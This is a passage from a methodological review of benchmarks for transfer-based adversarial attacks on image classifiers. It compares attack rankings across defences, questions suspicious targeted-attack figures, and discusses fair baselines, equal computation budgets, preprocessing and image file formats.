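The randomised smoothing column starts lower, at 26.2%, and MI-FGSM scores only 1.2 points higher than I-FGSM there. The guided denoiser and DiffPure columns start at 5.9% and 8.7%, so errors on clean images can distort their scores much less. An average over the five defences therefore combines columns where the attack causes nearly all the errors with columns where many errors may have occurred without it.

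### Rankings that depend on the target

Which of two attacks works better can depend on the target, as with input diversity (DIM) and gradient smoothing (TIM). Wang and colleagues added each separately to MI-FGSM. The first row averages their results for the seven undefended networks other than the surrogate. All figures are success rates in per cent.

| Target | MI-FGSM | Input diversity | Gradient smoothing |
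|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, average of seven | 34.3 | 50.9 | 31.1 |
| AT | 40.6 | 41.4 | 41.7 |
| HGD | 17.9 | 42.0 | 25.4 |
| RS | 27.4 | 28.8 | 32.5 |
| NRP | 58.5 | 58.3 | 56.6 |
| DiffPure | 13.3 | 19.9 | 32.3 |

Input diversity does better than gradient smoothing on all seven undefended networks, by almost 20 points on average. Gradient smoothing leads by 12 points on DiffPure and also leads on randomised smoothing. Its lead on the adversarially trained network is too small to mean much. The reversal on DiffPure makes sense if the noise DiffPure adds drowns out fine-grained perturbations, leaving mainly the broad patches that gradient smoothing produces.

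Which attack works best depends on the particular defense. Input diversity does much better than smoothing against the guided denoiser. Dong and colleagues found in 2019 that smoothing helped greatly against that denoiser, but they added it to input diversity, so their result doesn't imply that smoothing alone would beat input diversity alone.

The ranking of newer attacks also depends on the target. SIA fools VGG-16 more often than MFI, which mixes fine detail from other images into the input (94.3% against 84.6%), but MFI does better against DiffPure (46.5% against 27.8%). OPS beats DRA on 11 of the 13 targets. DRA does better on the adversarially trained network and randomised smoothing, the two targets whose defence involves training the classifier on altered images. The other three defences clean the image first.

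The benchmark's overall average hides these differences. It weights all 13 targets equally, and eight are undefended, so it mostly reflects success on ordinary networks. It also includes the surrogate, where the attack is white-box and doesn't test transfer. FGSM fooled the surrogate on only half the images, while I-FGSM fooled it almost every time. With the surrogate included, FGSM averages 30.3% and I-FGSM 27.7%. Without it, the averages are 28.7% and 21.7%, and FGSM's lead grows from 2.6 points to 7.

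### Targeted attacks

A classifier's mistakes on unaltered images almost never inflate a targeted attack's success rate, because a mistake counts only if it matches the chosen label. For targeted attacks, Wang and colleagues raised the number of steps from 10 to 300 and kept the other main settings. The table gives some of their success rates in per cent.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | HGD | AT | RS | NRP | DiffPure |
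|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODI | 21.3 | 5.4 | 31.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| CFM | 54.2 | 21.6 | 54.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Everywhere | 64.2 | 23.0 | 56.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| M3D | 89.2 | 32.5 | 80.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| L2T | 80.5 | 41.5 | 86.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| OPS | 19.7 | 13.0 | 70.0 | 45.2 | 36.3 | 48.8 | 39.1 |

Nearly all the attacks fail against four of the five defences. Apart from OPS, the only success rate above 3.5% against those four is 18.1%, from an ensemble attack on NRP. The guided denoiser gives little protection, and several attacks produce the attacker's chosen label more than half the time.

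The defence figures in the OPS row are probably wrong. Every other attack scores at most 0.3% on the adversarially trained network, while OPS scores 45.2%, more than twice its rate on VGG-16. Wang and colleagues also write that all the attacks had limited effect against defences, which doesn't fit the OPS results. The OPS figures may count any wrong label as a success, instead of only the chosen one. The rates on the adversarially trained network and randomised smoothing would look normal for an untargeted attack. Until someone repeats the test, these figures are poor evidence that targeted attacks can beat the defences.

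The same results also cast doubt on Wang and colleagues' conclusion that attacks designed for targeted use generally outperform untargeted attacks adapted to the task. Among the attacks that transform the input, the four targeted designs average 20.7% over all 13 targets, while the four adapted attacks other than OPS average 30.4%. L2T, an untargeted design that learns which transformations to apply, has the best average of all at 56.6%. The Everywhere attack, which Wang and colleagues call the state of the art, averages 41.3%.

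### Finding a fair baseline

A new attack can look like an advance because it was compared with a weak one. Wang and colleagues found many examples. Variance tuning (VMI-FGSM), published in 2021, corrects each gradient using gradients at nearby points and averages 52.7% over the 13 targets. Of the 19 attacks in the same category published since 2022, nine have a lower average. One of them, PC-I-FGSM from 2023, only equals MI-FGSM's 38.3%.

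The same problem appears among input transformation attacks. The resizing attack that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2020 (DEM in the benchmark) averages 68.1%. Of the 15 later attacks in this category, seven score lower, one ties and seven score higher. A researcher who left DEM out of the comparison could present a weaker attack as an improvement.

Comparing attacks across categories can also mislead. Input transformations often do better than attacks that change only how the gradient is accumulated, so a new input transformation can look strong just because its baselines come from the second group. The two types can also be combined, since one changes the image and the other changes the update. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing attacks within a category and then testing how well they combine with attacks from other categories.

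Comparing attacks only within their own category also has a drawback, because some attacks belong to more than one. LLTA, for example, randomly resizes and pads the image but also alters the surrogate. The benchmark lists it among attacks that change the model. Comparing it only with that group would give it an advantage from input diversity, which most of the others lack.

In 2023, Li and colleagues introduced TA-Bench, a benchmark covering more than 30 methods. They argued that a change to the surrogate model or its gradients should improve on a baseline that uses the best available combination of transformations and update rules. An improvement over plain I-FGSM may disappear once both attacks use that combination.

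To find the combination, they tested the possible mixtures on ten surrogates, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and one network built from simpler layers. They report the other models' accuracy on the attacked images, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The attacks used a budget of ε = 8 and 100 steps.

The best mixture used input diversity, shifted images, random noise, random removal of patches from the perturbation, and a form of momentum. It left the target models with 42.42% accuracy, averaged over all the surrogates. Using ordinary momentum instead changed this to 42.46%, so the newer rule added almost nothing. The two rules may well differ more when tested alone, but an attacker can use the whole mixture.

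Combining every technique didn't give the strongest attack. Classification accuracy under attack rose to 43.12% when Li and colleagues added copies at different brightness scales, and to 44.11% when they added Admix, which blends in images from other classes. They also found that shifting the input worked better than smoothing its gradient, the shortcut used in the original translation-invariant attack. The two operations are evidently not interchangeable, which contradicts an assumption used to derive the shortcut.

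TA-Bench and the 2026 benchmark both report scores for PI-FGSM, but they use the name for two unrelated attacks. The one in TA-Bench uses the previous gradient to guide its momentum, while the one in the 2026 benchmark spreads excess perturbation to neighbouring pixels.

A comparison can also be unfair because one attacker knows more than another. In their 2023 review, Suya and colleagues found papers that gave a new attack more information than the older attacks it beat. In one case, the older attack could query the target but had no surrogate models. When Suya and colleagues gave the older attack surrogates too, the newer attack's claimed advantage disappeared.

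Suya and colleagues found a related problem among query attacks that receive the target's few highest confidence scores. They built an attack that outperformed earlier ones in this setting, but it still did worse than attacks that receive only the predicted label. An attacker who sees the scores also sees the label and could ignore the rest, so attacks in this setting need to be compared with the best label-only attack, even though it was designed for attackers with less information.

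### Equal computation

Two attacks with ten steps each may need very different amounts of computation. Computing gradients takes most of the time, and their number is roughly

$$G = T \cdot m \cdot K$$

where T is the number of steps, m the number of copies or nearby points at each step, and K the number of surrogates. With one surrogate and ten steps, MI-FGSM needs 10 gradients, with or without input diversity. An attack that averages over 20 copies needs 200, and with four surrogates it needs 800.

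These extra copies can explain much of a newer attack's lead. By 2022, tests that gave every attack the same number of copies had found that input diversity outperformed all the similar attacks that followed it. Li and colleagues note that averaging over several copies can improve any attack that transforms the input, so they allowed only one copy per step in their comparison of mixtures.

The 2026 results are consistent with this. Input diversity averages 49.6% with one copy per step, while DEM, which uses several, averages 68.1%. SIA, a much later attack, averages 71.1%, which is 21.5 points above input diversity but only 3 above DEM. The number of copies can't explain all of DEM's improvement over input diversity, since DEM also resizes more strongly.

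Wang and colleagues recommend that authors report how much computation their attacks need, but their own tables don't list it. They fix the number of steps and let the number of gradients per step vary by method, which weakens some of their criticism of newer attacks. VMI-FGSM computes gradients at several nearby points in every step, while AI-FGTM, one of the attacks it beats, changes the step size and momentum without extra gradients. AI-FGTM could still be the better choice for an attacker with little computing time.

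Suya and colleagues prefer to compare attacks by running time, because real attackers want the highest success rate they can get in the time they have, however many iterations it takes. In their tests, some attacks ran for more iterations and reached higher success rates when given equal time than when given an equal number of steps. But running time depends on the hardware and on how well the code is written, so it is harder to reproduce than a count of gradients.

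Giving the older attack more steps may not make the comparison fair either, because I-FGSM transfers less well the longer it runs. An older attack allowed 200 gradients may do better with 10 steps that each use 20 copies of the image than with 200 steps that each use one. A fair test would give each attack the same amount of computation, try several ways of using it, and keep the best settings, chosen on models outside the final comparison.

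Most attackers can also compute more than 10 gradients per image. If they have one valuable image and plenty of time, the highest achievable success rate matters more than the rate with little computation. Plotting success rate against computation would help readers interested in either rate, because it would show which attack succeeds most often for a given amount of computation.

### Weights, preprocessing and saved images

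Torchvision, a widely used library of image models, now includes newer ResNet weights trained with stronger image alterations. Wang and colleagues report that these versions are more robust, and recommend using them by selecting the library's "DEFAULT" weights. An attack that does well on the old ResNet-50 may do worse on the new one, although both are listed in tables under the same name. Naming the exact version is safer than writing "DEFAULT", because a later update could change which weights that setting loads.

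Targets also prepare their input in different ways. A ResNet-50 might enlarge an image to 256 by 256 pixels and then cut out the central 224 by 224. Li and colleagues found that many attack papers skipped this step and fed the adversarial image directly to the network. With I-FGSM images made on a ResNet-50, restoring each target's normal preparation raised average accuracy from 86.16% to 87.79%, which removed about an eighth of the errors. Like random resizing, this preparation moves the perturbation relative to the network's filters.

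The last fault is that several studies pass adversarial images to the target with fractional pixel values. Attack software usually computes such values, but a real image file normally holds whole numbers from 0 to 255, so it has to store 131.3 as 131. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend saving the images in a standard format, such as PNG or JPG, before testing them.

PNG compression is lossless, so the target receives exactly the whole-number pixel values that the researcher saved. The only change comes from rounding fractional values, which moves each one by at most 0.5, or about 3% of a perturbation budget of 16. This should rarely matter, though it could affect attacks that search for the smallest possible perturbation.

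Saving the images as JPG, by contrast, applies the JPEG defence before every target in the table, including those labelled "undefended". A column for DiffPure then shows results for JPEG compression followed by DiffPure, and a column for JPEG compression shows results for two rounds of compression.

The extra compression could also change how the attacks rank. It removes more of a fine-grained perturbation than of a broad patch, so attacks that use gradient smoothing would gain an advantage unrelated to the targets. Compression can also move some pixels more than ε away from the original, which breaks the limit that makes attacks comparable. Checking the ε limit before saving the images would miss this.

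PNG is therefore the better format for a general comparison. If a real system accepts only JPG files, researchers should include compression in the test, state the quality setting, and save the clean images the same way before measuring the clean error.
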